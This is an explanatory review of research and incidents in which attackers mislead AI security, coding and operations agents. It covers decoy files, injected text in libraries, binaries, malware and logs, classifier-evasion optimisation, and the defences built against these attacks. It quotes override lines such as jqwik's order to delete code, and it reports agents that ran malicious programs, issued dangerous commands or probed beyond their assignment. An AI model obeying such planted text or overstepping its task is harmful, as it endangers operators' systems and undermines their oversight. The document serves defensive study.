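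This seems to contradict Pasquini and colleagues, who found that scrambled code made agents suspicious. The results may differ because models respond differently to files they can't read. Opus 4.5 refused such files in Praetorian's test, whereas the small models carried on with the task, apparently without treating the files as a reason to stop. The decoys also differed, so this is only a guess.

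The Danish firm Baldur ran the other test, using ARTEX with the larger GLM-5.3. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, reports that Baldur left what looked like leaked decryption keys in its home page's code, which led to a script that would open a connection back to the firm. The agent was interested at first, then suspected a trap. Baldur then made the script tedious to examine, with error messages that demanded a series of elaborate steps, and the agent ran it without examining it. Landymore calls this prompt injection, and the error messages did tell the agent what to do, so it isn't a pure case of agent-phishing. Still, Baldur's agent and Praetorian's both gave up examining the harmful file itself once that became difficult.

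*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how Baldur also misdirected ARTEX with a false address record. The record gave one of the firm's web names the address that every computer uses to refer to itself. With the help of some bait on the home page, this led ARTEX to treat the name as part of its target and start building tools to scan its own machine. The trick only wasted the operator's money, but it shows that an attacker can mislead an agent about which machine it is targeting as well as about what it is running.

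### Would a more capable model notice?

These agents are built to find flaws in software, so a more capable one could find the flaw in the vault program before running it. It might also work out the file format and write its own decryption program, which would probably lack the planted bug. Pasquini and colleagues accept that future models may get better at detecting the deception.

Cordeiro and colleagues show that recognising a honeypot can depend heavily on whether a model knows what to look for. They had three reasoning models attack eleven network set-ups, some of which contained well-known honeypot software. The agents correctly identified 19% of the honeypots with an ordinary prompt and 97% with a prompt that explained the known signs of each type. With the second prompt, they mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The signs turned up about equally often in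 both conditions, so the agents with the ordinary prompt had usually seen the evidence but failed to interpret it.

But the knowledge that helped in *Rouxii* was of published signs of widely used programs. An attacker can make that knowledge obsolete by building a new decoy for a single trap, which would have no published signs. The models in the agent-phishing experiment had received a general warning about their environment, but it made no visible difference.

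A model that finds the bug must still decide whether to run the program. Plenty of legitimate software has bugs, so an agent that refused to run any flawed program would miss real leaks and abandon useful tools. It would instead have to check whether the file it is handling exploits that flaw, and repeat the check for everything it picks up during a job. The attacker can spend weeks on one trap and test it on the same commercial models that agents use before any agent visits.

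*Conartist* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, planted a false error in an application's log and presented a harmful script as the necessary repair. This appeared to influence the agents' judgement of whether the script was safe. Greater suspicion can also cause problems. In another of the paper's examples, the agent recognised the attack and refused to take part, but only after investigating beyond the limits of its assignment. A security agent that does this could probe a system that its operator has no right to touch.

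Better models help the attacker too. Pasquini and colleagues already use an AI pipeline to invent the cover stories and write the flawed programs, and they expect such programs to become stealthier as models improve. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a related experiment with email phishing, shows how this could work. It tested email agents on existing phishing messages and then on messages that another system had refined using the agents' responses. Some agents that did well on the existing messages missed the refined ones or complied with their requests.

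*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a study by the security vendor Horizon3.ai, compares 21 models with 47 human red-team members and concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. The study covers decoys in general. I expect new models will soon recognise the password vault, if only because its design is now public. They are less likely to recognise a trap that an attacker has revised until those same models fell for it.

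## What can go wrong when an agent examines suspicious code or malware?

An agent that reviews unfamiliar code or malware may be reading files whose author wants the review to fail. The agent may run a malicious program, putting the operator's machine at risk. It may report a harmful file as safe, leading someone to install it. Or it may give up without reaching a verdict, so nobody learns what the file does. These harms can overlap, because agents tend to run a malicious program only after wrongly deciding that it is safe.

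### Friendly Fire

In Friendly Fire, the demonstration with the altered geopy library, the AI Now Institute tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers asked the agents in one line to security-test the folder, added no plugins or custom configuration, and let Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review" approve most commands.

The trap consisted of three new files and a few lines of documentation. The first file was a script that referred to several well-known code-checking tools but also started the second file, a compiled program containing the attacker's code. Compiled programs are hard to read because they have already been translated into instructions for the processor. The third file had the same name as the program but held readable source code for a harmless security checker. The documentation recommended running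 the script before submitting changes to the library.

The agents examined the program alongside this source code before running it. The researchers had noticed that Claude Code often disassembles a program before running it, translating the processor's instructions back into a readable form. So they had copied pieces of text from the harmless source code into the harmful program to make the two look related. According to the researchers, these files made the program look safe, but weren't enough to make the agents run it without the recommendation in the documentation.

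Nothing in geopy's own code uses the program, so a developer who installed the altered library without reviewing it wouldn't have started the attacker's code. Reviewing the library was therefore more dangerous than using it. The institute adds that some development teams update their libraries automatically. If such a team has an agent vet each update, a hijacked library could trigger the attack without anyone asking for a review.

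The documentation, which the institute calls a prompt injection, is a borderline case. The text recommends running a script, as the documentation of many legitimate projects does, and never addresses an AI. In this respect it resembles agent-phishing. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any injection attempts, neither model found one.

In some runs, the agents noticed warning signs but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source code weren't part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match the source code. Better detection would not have helped in these runs, because the agents already had good reason to stop.

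The demonstration shows that the attack can work on four models, including three the researchers hadn't designed it for. The institute writes that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but it gives no success rate and warns that results can vary from run to run.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. The institute informed both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but it reports no reply or fix from either. Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through Claude Code's configuration files. Ordinary documentation is harder to restrict, because an agent needs to read it to understand what a library does.

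### jqwik

Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik, tried to get agents to do damage with their own tools, without the harmful program that Friendly Fire needed. Whenever someone ran tests with version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, it printed a line telling AI agents to disregard their instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that Link hid this line from people by having the library print control codes after it that erase the current line on a terminal. Coding agents usually capture a program's raw output, where the line remains.

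An agent reads test results to find out what it needs to repair, so they are a good place to put text meant to reach it. According to the blog post *protestware for coding agents* (2026), error messages, package descriptions and comments in borrowed code can reach an agent in the same way. The post also says security scanners would miss the change to jqwik, because they look for things like network connections, changes to files and scrambled code, and the new version only printed a short sentence in plain English. The release would also pass checks on where it came from, since the real maintainer had published it through the normal process.

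Earlier protest software did its damage directly. In 2022, for example, the package node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian and Belarusian addresses. A scanner can in principle find such code. But jqwik contained no deletion code, and the user's own agent would have done any deleting, with the user's permissions.

A developer found the line two days after the release, in the logs of an automated update. The developer reported that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, had flagged the line during the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. The AI Now Institute writes that other agents did not stop, but does not name them. Snyk found little sign of real damage and warned that weaker agents might obey the line. The evidence includes no documented case of a particular agent deleting someone's work.

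Link objects to generative AI on ethical grounds and described the line as open resistance. After complaints, he released version 1.10.1, which no longer contains a request to delete anything and hides its message only if the user enables hiding. The new message tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results. It is much milder, but a security agent that obeyed it would leave evidence out of its report.

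### How a program's text reaches the model

In both of these cases, the agent could read source code or plain output, but malware usually arrives as a compiled program without its source code. Compiling discards the programmer's comments and often the names of functions and variables. To work out what such a program does, analysts use a decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, which reconstructs approximate C code. An agent can call Ghidra through a connector, and Ghidra's output then goes into the model's next prompt.

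The reconstructed code includes text that the malware's author wrote. Messages, file names and web addresses in the program generally appear word for word, and so do function names if the author left them in. The author also chooses much of the file's metadata, such as the product name, version number and build date. Ghidra can therefore pass an attacker's text to the model even when it reconstructs the code correctly.

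Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, argues that the danger comes from how the system uses this text after extracting it. The system may treat the text as an instruction, as proof of what the program does, or as an established fact to store in its notes. Each use requires something the text alone can't provide, such as the analyst's permission or evidence that the program behaves as the text says.

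### Making an agent describe a different program

*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, Naval Postgraduate School, 2026) describes programs built to make an agent misreport what they do. The agent used the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each program contained a string that imitated the agent's conversation, with a remark that the decompilation had gone wrong, then a fake second result from Ghidra showing a different program's code, and finally a statement that the analysis was complete. Compilers drop text that a program never uses, so the researchers gave the string a trivial role in each program.

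They used a genetic algorithm to find wording that worked. It starts with a list of candidate sentences, scores them, keeps the best and combines or rewords those to make new candidates. The score depends on how likely the model is to produce the false report that the attacker wants:

log P(report | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the false report, and the prompt contains the agent's instructions, the real decompiled code and the planted string. To calculate this score, the attacker needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get from an open model.

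The attack succeeded on all four programs tested. One program only printed "Hello, World!", but the agent reported that it printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another created a file if it didn't already exist, but the agent reported that it added two numbers. The same files also misled the much larger gpt-oss-120b, without a new search. For the first program, that model listed "Hello, World!" among the printed text but ignored it in its conclusion. In another case, it attributed leftover traces of the real program to reused old code.

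The programs were tiny, and Crawford and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models. Ghidra cuts off strings at 2,048 characters, which limits how complicated the fake program can be. A person reading the decompiled code would easily notice such a long, strange string, so the attack mainly threatens analysis that nobody checks.

### Detecting the planted text

In a follow-up, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tried to catch these strings before they reached the model. They built 20 attack programs, containing 24 altered functions in total, and tested two detectors.

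The first detector was a pattern filter that searched for text in angle brackets, because the planted strings used markers in angle brackets to imitate the start of a new turn in the conversation. When the researchers switched to square brackets, the filter caught none of the 20 altered programs, and many of the attacks still worked. Successful attacks fell from 20 to 8 with Qwen3-8B and from 13 to 10 with gpt-oss-120b. A model doesn't need the exact marker to be misled, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely heavily on style to infer who is speaking.

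The second detector was a classifier, a small neural network built on top of another Qwen model. The researchers drew its training and test data from 100 ordinary programs and 40 with planted strings. On the test data, it caught every malicious text, though about one in six of its alarms was false. When it read the list of strings that Ghidra extracts from a file, it also flagged all 20 attack programs, whichever brackets the programs used, but in the decompiled code it flagged only 15 of the 24 altered functions.

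The researchers then took the attacker's side again. They found a way to store a string so that it appeared in the decompiled code but not in the list of strings. A classifier that checked only the list never saw it, and 18 of the 20 programs misled the agent. Against a classifier that read the decompiled code, they had the genetic algorithm maximise a combined score:

log(1 − P(malicious)) + λ log P(report | prompt)

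The first term rewards wording that the classifier labels as harmless, the second rewards wording that produces the false report, and λ sets their relative weight. The algorithm found strings that achieved both aims for 13 of the 20 programs.

This attacker could calculate the classifier's exact score, which an outsider usually can't do with a company's private detector. The classifier was also small and trained on examples from collections of beginners' C programs. A larger one with better training data would probably be harder to evade. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to rely on a text filter alone, particularly if the attacker can get a copy to practise on.

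### Marking text as data and checking actions

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether text in a program could get a model to propose an unsafe action. The main experiment tested two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 small programs each, giving 40 cases. The models proposed the planted action in 35 of these cases, but in none of the 40 cases that used clean versions of the same programs. Presenting the program's text as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced unsafe proposals to 15.

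An ordinary program outside the model then blocked all 15 by comparing each proposed action with a list of permitted tools and with what the analyst had authorised. It also approved all 40 matching requests that really came from the analyst. Text from the examined file never counted as permission, so the program didn't need to recognise an attack.

Operators shouldn't expect the rate of 35 out of 40 in practice. When Santos-Grueiro repeated the test with live output from the analysis tools Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. Evidently, how a system presents a file's contents matters a great deal. The programs were also all harmless ones written for the experiment.

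### A cover story for malware

A malware author can get a favourable verdict from a language model without giving it any instructions. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied malware triage, the first quick sorting of suspicious files. In its set-up, a conventional program extracts a file's text, its metadata and a list of the operating-system functions it uses. A language model reads this summary and rates the file as benign, suspicious or malicious, or declines to decide.

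The researchers took real malware and added a small block of text that the computer never executes. The text presented the file as part of a legitimate security product. Security products do many of the same things as malware, such as monitoring other programs, capturing the screen and starting automatically with the computer. The added text therefore gave the model an innocent explanation for the evidence without hiding any of it.

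Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of 50 unaltered Windows samples as malicious. The researchers then added the cover story to those 35 samples and to a separate set of 40 malicious Linux files. The table shows how three models rated the altered files.

| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: anything below malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: anything below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
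| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Openly worded instructions changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign, but false explanations of what a file was could still mislead the model. Their effect depended heavily on how well they fitted the file. In a separate comparison on the same samples, a vague claim that the file was an academic sample turned 40% of Gemini's verdicts to benign. Presenting it as a penetration-testing tool raised this to 51%, and as a security product testing itself, to 83%. The security product explanation fitted the Linux files less well, because most of them resembled malware for hijacking internet-connected devices.

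GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a Windows sample benign, but a lower rating can still help an attacker by moving a file down an analyst's queue. The figures for these two models may overstate the cover story's effect, because Choi and colleagues selected the 35 samples by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT or Claude may have rated some of them below malicious even without the cover story. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, and its poor result may not apply to newer Gemini models.

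When Claude stood by its verdict that a file was malicious, it often cited the cover story as suspicious, since real products rarely contain explanations addressed to people taking them apart. To encourage this reasoning in Gemini, the researchers told it that the attacker controls the text in a file and that it should verify any claims there. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35, which is still far too many for a tool that decides which files a person looks at.

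The researchers' preferred remedy is to check the claims before the model sees them. A legitimate Windows product normally carries a digital signature that a conventional program can verify. The model would then receive the company name with a note that the signature confirms it, contradicts it or is missing. They didn't test this version, but it wouldn't depend on the model's ability to detect convincing false claims.

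Using more analysis tools can make a false claim more convincing. A single string naming a capability, such as password theft, may appear in the output of Ghidra, r2pipe and angr and look like three independent confirmations. In an experiment with 16 programs and two models, Santos-Grueiro applied two rules to the same 32 draft reports. The first rule counted each tool's record separately and accepted the false claim in all 32 reports. The second grouped records with a common origin before counting them, and it rejected the false claim every time while accepting all 32 properly supported claims. In a subset of eight programs, reports based on only one tool never had enough apparent evidence for the false claim to pass even the first rule. An operator can apply the grouping rule only if the system records where each piece of evidence came from.

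### Two samples from the field

Malware authors have begun to try such tricks themselves. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained a paragraph telling any AI that read it to forget its instructions, behave like a calculator and report that it had found no malware.

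Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The rest of the program also looked like an experiment. It collected private login keys but only printed them on the screen, and it set up an anonymous network connection that it never used. The program mattered mainly because it was the first public sign that a malware author was thinking about AI analysts.

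A year later, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found a more serious attempt. Its report *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and lets its controller run commands remotely through the messaging service Telegram. The team attributes it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. When the report came out, no antivirus engine on VirusTotal detected the file from its contents, although Apple's built-in protection recognised that exact copy.

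Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages. They report expired access tokens, a lack of memory, full disks and repeated failures, and some warn that the file contains an injection. The markers around them imitate those an analysis tool might use to separate the file's contents from the tool's own messages. A model that treats the fake messages as real would respond as if its own session were breaking down, and might cut the analysis short or refuse to continue.

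A false out-of-memory error may serve an attacker better than a request for a clean verdict. Code for stealing passwords contradicts a note telling the model to report no malware, whereas tools do run out of memory, and stopping is then a sensible response. The attacker benefits even if the verdict is only undecided, which Choi and colleagues rank closer to benign than to suspicious because it triggers no immediate action by an analyst. An operator can remove much of this advantage by sending every failed or unfinished analysis to a person.

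SentinelLABS doesn't report testing whether Gaslight's messages work. The Naval Postgraduate School experiments show that a fake conversation inside a program can mislead open models, including one that the researchers hadn't tuned it for. However, those researchers could copy the format of the agent's conversation, while Gaslight's developers had probably never seen the prompts of the analysis tools they were targeting. The AgentSnare tests on hacking agents also found that newer models resist many fixed injections. Gaslight is good evidence that capable attackers consider AI analysts worth targeting, but it doesn't show that attackers can reliably stop those analysts.

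SentinelLABS mentions two other attempts to interfere with AI analysis. The security firm Socket found malicious code called Hades that opened with a fake prompt-injection header. Leaked code from Shai-Hulud, another piece of malware, contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it.

### Is it safe to read a file without running it?

Analysts can examine a file without running it (static analysis) or run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does (dynamic analysis). Static analysis is normally safer, but only if the tool has a sound parser, the part that reads a file's bytes and works out what they represent. The attacker chooses those bytes, and could, for example, make the file give the length of a piece of text as 100 characters when the text is much longer. A parser that doesn't check the length may set aside too little memory, overwrite part of its own program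 and execute the attacker's instructions. The password vault in the agent-phishing experiment exploited a similar failure to check values in a file.

A sound parser treats every byte in a file as data. If a simple string-listing tool with such a parser finds an instruction to run a program, it prints the instruction like any other string. Developers can test a parser with millions of malformed files and fix the faults they find. They can also write it in a programming language that prevents certain classes of memory errors.

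An agent that calls tools such as Ghidra inherits any flaws in these parsers. It also adds a second stage, in which the model interprets the text that the parser extracted. Nobody can give a comparable guarantee for this stage. Choi and colleagues point out that their cover story works even when the parser does everything correctly, because the mistake happens later, when the model interprets the text.

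If a model can only write a report, its mistake affects only what the report says. An agent with a command line can also act on the mistake and run a file that the operator expected it only to read. The agents in Friendly Fire did this when they moved from static to dynamic analysis on their own, on the machine they were already using. Check Point Research had noted in 2025 that some analysts were connecting models to their reverse-engineering tools and even letting the models run shell commands.

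The AI Now Institute recommends not giving untrusted material to any agent that can execute arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. SentinelLABS advises developers of triage tools to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. This is difficult in malware analysis because the file's text is often some of the best evidence. An analyst who removed all of it would lose much of the benefit of using a model.

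Santos-Grueiro's system lets the model read the text and choose from a fixed set of analysis tools, but gives it no general command line and prevents it from running a program or contacting an address suggested in the file. In the test with live tools, the system completed the task and reported correctly in 31 of 32 sessions, both with clean programs and with programs containing planted text. When the analyst asked for a particular operation, the system authorised and carried it out in all 32 sessions, but the model then reported correctly in only six.

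## How do attackers reach defensive agents through logs and alerts?

Attackers can reach an agent more easily through logs than through files, because with a file they have to get the operator to download it or ask for a review. Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions using records from web servers, login pages and other services. Anyone who contacts one of these services adds a line to its log and chooses some of the words in it.

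### From a web request to the model's prompt

A browser that requests a web page sends the page's address and a short description of itself, called the user agent. The sender can put any text in either, and the server copies both into its log. When an alert goes off or an analyst asks a question, the defensive agent fetches the recent log entries into the model's prompt. Usernames from failed logins can reach the prompt the same way.

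The server can't refuse to record hostile text, because recording it is one of the log's purposes. If someone tries to break into a database by typing database commands into a web form, those commands are the evidence. Errors are especially useful to an attacker. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) that developers need to know which input caused a failure, so error records usually include it. An attacker can therefore plant text by requesting pages that don't exist or trying to log in as an invented user. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud providers should record such input faithfully, and that by doing so they pass the attacker's words to every program that reads the log.

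The security company Tenable found this weakness in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial product that explains log entries to Google Cloud customers. In Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), the researchers sent a request to a mock victim's service, without logging in, and planted text in the request's user agent field. The text began with the punctuation that closes a log field, so the rest seemed to be outside the log entry. Acting as the customer, they then asked Gemini to explain the entry, and its summary included a link to their password-phishing page. The interface hid the full log entry unless the user expanded it. In response, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable.

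Tenable also argued that planted text could make Gemini look up a customer's cloud resources and leak the results through a link, but it didn't demonstrate this.

### When the agent only reports

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's judgement of an attack. They tested four kinds of text:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a supposed security administrator approving the entry
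- forged structure, such as a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict
- an order dressed up to look like encoded data.

The model had to label each log entry, summarise the incident or recommend a response. It did this with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder. The third used the tags without the filter and restricted the model's output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The experiment had 48 conditions in total, each with 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 recorded attacks.

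Direct orders never got an attack labelled as benign, and orders disguised as encoded data failed on every task. The table shows the success rates of the other two kinds.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
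| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, probably because summarizing requires choosing what to include and how much weight to give it. Even when the forged structure succeeded 96% of the time, the model rarely labeled the attack benign. It left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that checked only for attacks labeled benign would have missed nearly all of these failures.

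Pandey and Bhujang report that attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages include the two kinds of text that hardly ever work, which an attacker would soon stop using. With fixed answers, the better of the other two still succeeded 33% of the time on labelling, 38% on summaries and 20% on recommended responses.

The experiment used only gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Larger current models would probably do better, as some did against the cover stories in malware, but the experiment didn't measure by how much. The results also show how quickly such findings go out of date. The researchers built a simple simulator based on earlier studies, which predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labelling, but in the experiment they never succeeded.

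Planted text can also cause false alerts. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) reports that planted text made agents alter the details of an attack, hide it, or invent events that could distract defenders from the real target. One affected product was a Microsoft tool that summarises Windows event logs. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* (2026), Microsoft decided the problem didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

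Analysts waste time investigating invented events. Indicators of compromise are the network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders search for and block, so invented ones could lead defenders to block something harmless. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that analysts may believe such indicators because the same system's other findings are sound.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) describes how text planted in a log, a support ticket or an agent's memory can mislead the first sorting of an alert, and how the error can then carry into the incident summary, the recommended response and the list of indicators. Each result looks plausible because it follows from the one before. So an agent that can only write reports may still do serious harm if another agent acts on them.

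### When the agent also makes repairs

Companies also use agents to keep their software running. These agents read logs and performance data, work out why something has failed, and propose or carry out a repair. They read much the same records as security agents and often have broad rights over the systems they maintain.

Pasquini and colleagues showed how an outsider could exploit those rights. Their attack program explored an application's public pages, then sent requests designed to fail, with planted text in every field it could change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The burst of errors also set off the alert that started the agent, so the attacker didn't have to wait for a real fault.

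The planted text gave a false explanation for the errors and suggested a repair. The repair might be to install software from a source the attacker controls, go back to a version with a known security flaw, or weaken a security setting. The attacker offers something that seems to complete the agent's task, as in the agent-phishing attacks that Pasquini's team later used against testing agents. An outsider who can only send web requests may thus get the agent to make a change with an administrator's rights.

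The researchers tried this on three applications, using two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and the three harmful repairs, with five runs of each combination. In 90% of the 180 runs, the agent chose the attacker's repair. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application, because the attacker's text reached the records only in web addresses, where encoding garbled it.

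Giving the agent a false diagnosis apparently works much better than giving it an order. Ten conventional injections, which give it orders, were tried in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised malicious activity and proposed countermeasures.

In some runs, the agent added correct details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which the attacker hadn't supplied. These details would make the repair more convincing to an engineer who had to approve it.

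### Copying a command or being influenced by it

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models on a similar task. The test used 32 planted commands, most of them presented as ordinary repair advice, in Amazon cloud logs, error reports and software build records. Each model saw every command five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model and prompt. One prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, another told it only to report problems, and the third told it to carry out fixes directly. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

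Shah counted two outcomes. The first was that the model's first dangerous command copied the planted one word for word. The second, "influence", was that the model issued any dangerous command, including one it came up with on its own. Shah also showed the models ten harmless records, five times each, to measure how often they issued dangerous commands without an attacker. The first three columns of figures below are for the prompt that allowed repairs.

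| Model | Copied the planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Copied when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
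| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The influence figures are hard to interpret without the results on harmless records. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with no attacker as under attack, so there is no sign that planted text raised its overall rate. However, it copied the attacker's command in 8.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the attacker's command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. Copying is the more serious failure because an attacker usually needs one particular command to run, though influence can still lead an agent to damage the system it is supposed to repair.

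Some of the harmless records were reports of past incidents that listed steps someone had already taken. Llama's 44% result suggests that an agent may repeat old repairs just because it reads about them, which would be dangerous even without an attack.

Six of the planted commands were meant to give the attacker remote code execution. Llama and Gemini each tried to run them in 29 of 30 trials. Six of the eight models did so at least five times, and the other two, both Claude models, never did. Disguising a command sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one blatant command in all five trials, but in all five trials of another, it tried to run a command that cited an invented company procedure.

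Shah concludes that spotting an injection doesn't stop a model from acting dangerously. The better evidence for this is a case in which Gemini recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system. Shah relies on Sonnet's results, which are weaker evidence. Sonnet spotted injections in 115 of 160 trials and issued dangerous commands in 31, but those 31 may all have been trials in which it didn't spot the injection.

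These tests date from April 2026 and several of the models were already old, so the range of results matters more than how the models ranked. Shah classified the commands using simple text patterns, a method Shah calls brittle, so some of the commands labelled "dangerous" may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar attack on programmers' agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website using Sentry contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers submit reports, so anyone can copy the key and submit a false report.

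The attacker writes an error report with a section that looks like advice from Sentry on fixing the problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with the errors, the agent fetches the report through a connector and may run the software package it recommends. The package runs with the developer's privileges and can read passwords and access keys on the developer's machine. The attacker can write the whole report, whereas in the attacks on server logs the attacker controlled only some fields of a record.

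Tenet calls this a new class of attack. However, Pasquini and colleagues had already described false errors with harmful repairs in August 2025. Their work and Shah's make Tenet's account of the mechanism credible, but all the figures for its scale come from Tenet:

- It found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. This counts the places where an attacker could submit a false report, and doesn't show how many of them let an agent act on such reports.
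- More than 100 agents acted on its planted errors. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) turns this into assistants at more than 100 companies, which is a different claim.
- The attack succeeded 85% of the time against Claude Code, according to the news site Forkast.
- Agents ran Tenet's code at large companies, including one in the Fortune 100, which it hasn't named.

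Tenet also says that no existing security control detects the attack. It has a commercial interest in that claim because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it specialises in securing AI agents, and it has released a tool to reduce the risk. According to SC Media, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publication, and Sentry added a content filter.

### What the defences cost in evidence

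Hiding the attacker's text from the model can also hide evidence of the attack. Google's change to Gemini avoids this because the user can still read a suspicious link as plain text, but it doesn't prevent misleading summaries. Putting tags around each field also keeps the evidence intact. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the tags helped considerably against false claims of authority in labelling, but forged structure still corrupted three quarters of the summaries.

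Commercial filters also removed hardly any evidence, mainly because they detected so few attacks. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's Model Armor caught none, though both recognised the same commands outside the log format. Pasquini and colleagues found that Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the false diagnoses in their test, while a research detector, DataSentinel, caught 15%. None of these three raised a false alarm.

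The phrase filter that Pandey and Bhujang tested was more effective, cutting the success of forged structure in summaries from 75% to 27%. They included 80 harmless logs in each condition but report no false-alarm rates, so the filter's effect on false alarms is unknown, and some of the improvement could have come from the model treating every log as suspicious. Ordinary visitors have no reason to address an AI analyst, so the planted text is a good sign of an attack, and a human analyst should be told about it even if the filter keeps it from the model.

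With fixed answers, the model still receives all the evidence, but the reader loses details such as which account the intruder used and what they tried to do there. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares report that filtering unsuited to the task made agents lose indicators of compromise. Their system chooses a defence based on the result it has to protect, such as the severity label or the list of indicators. They report that it lowered attack success without losing indicators.

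AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built for repair agents, removes much more. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a marker to the application and notes where the marker appears in the records. It then replaces whatever outsiders write in those places with neutral labels. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for instance, that one username caused ten errors. Human analysts keep the original log.

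This defence stopped every attack in the researchers' tests. To check whether it made the agent worse at its normal work, they had an agent work on 12 simulated faults three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. The comparison is fairly coarse, since the agent failed every run on five of the faults either way. But a small effect makes sense, because the faults came from things like wrong port settings, which had little to do with visitors' text.

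In security work, the agent often needs to examine the visitor's text itself. If AIOpsShield replaced a hostile database command with a label, the entry could look like an ordinary request. The researchers expect their attack to work on security operations centres too, but they haven't tested AIOpsShield there. As a compromise, a conventional detector could read the original text and attach its finding to the label. The agent could then identify known attacks without reading the attacker's words, but it would miss anything the detector didn't recognise.

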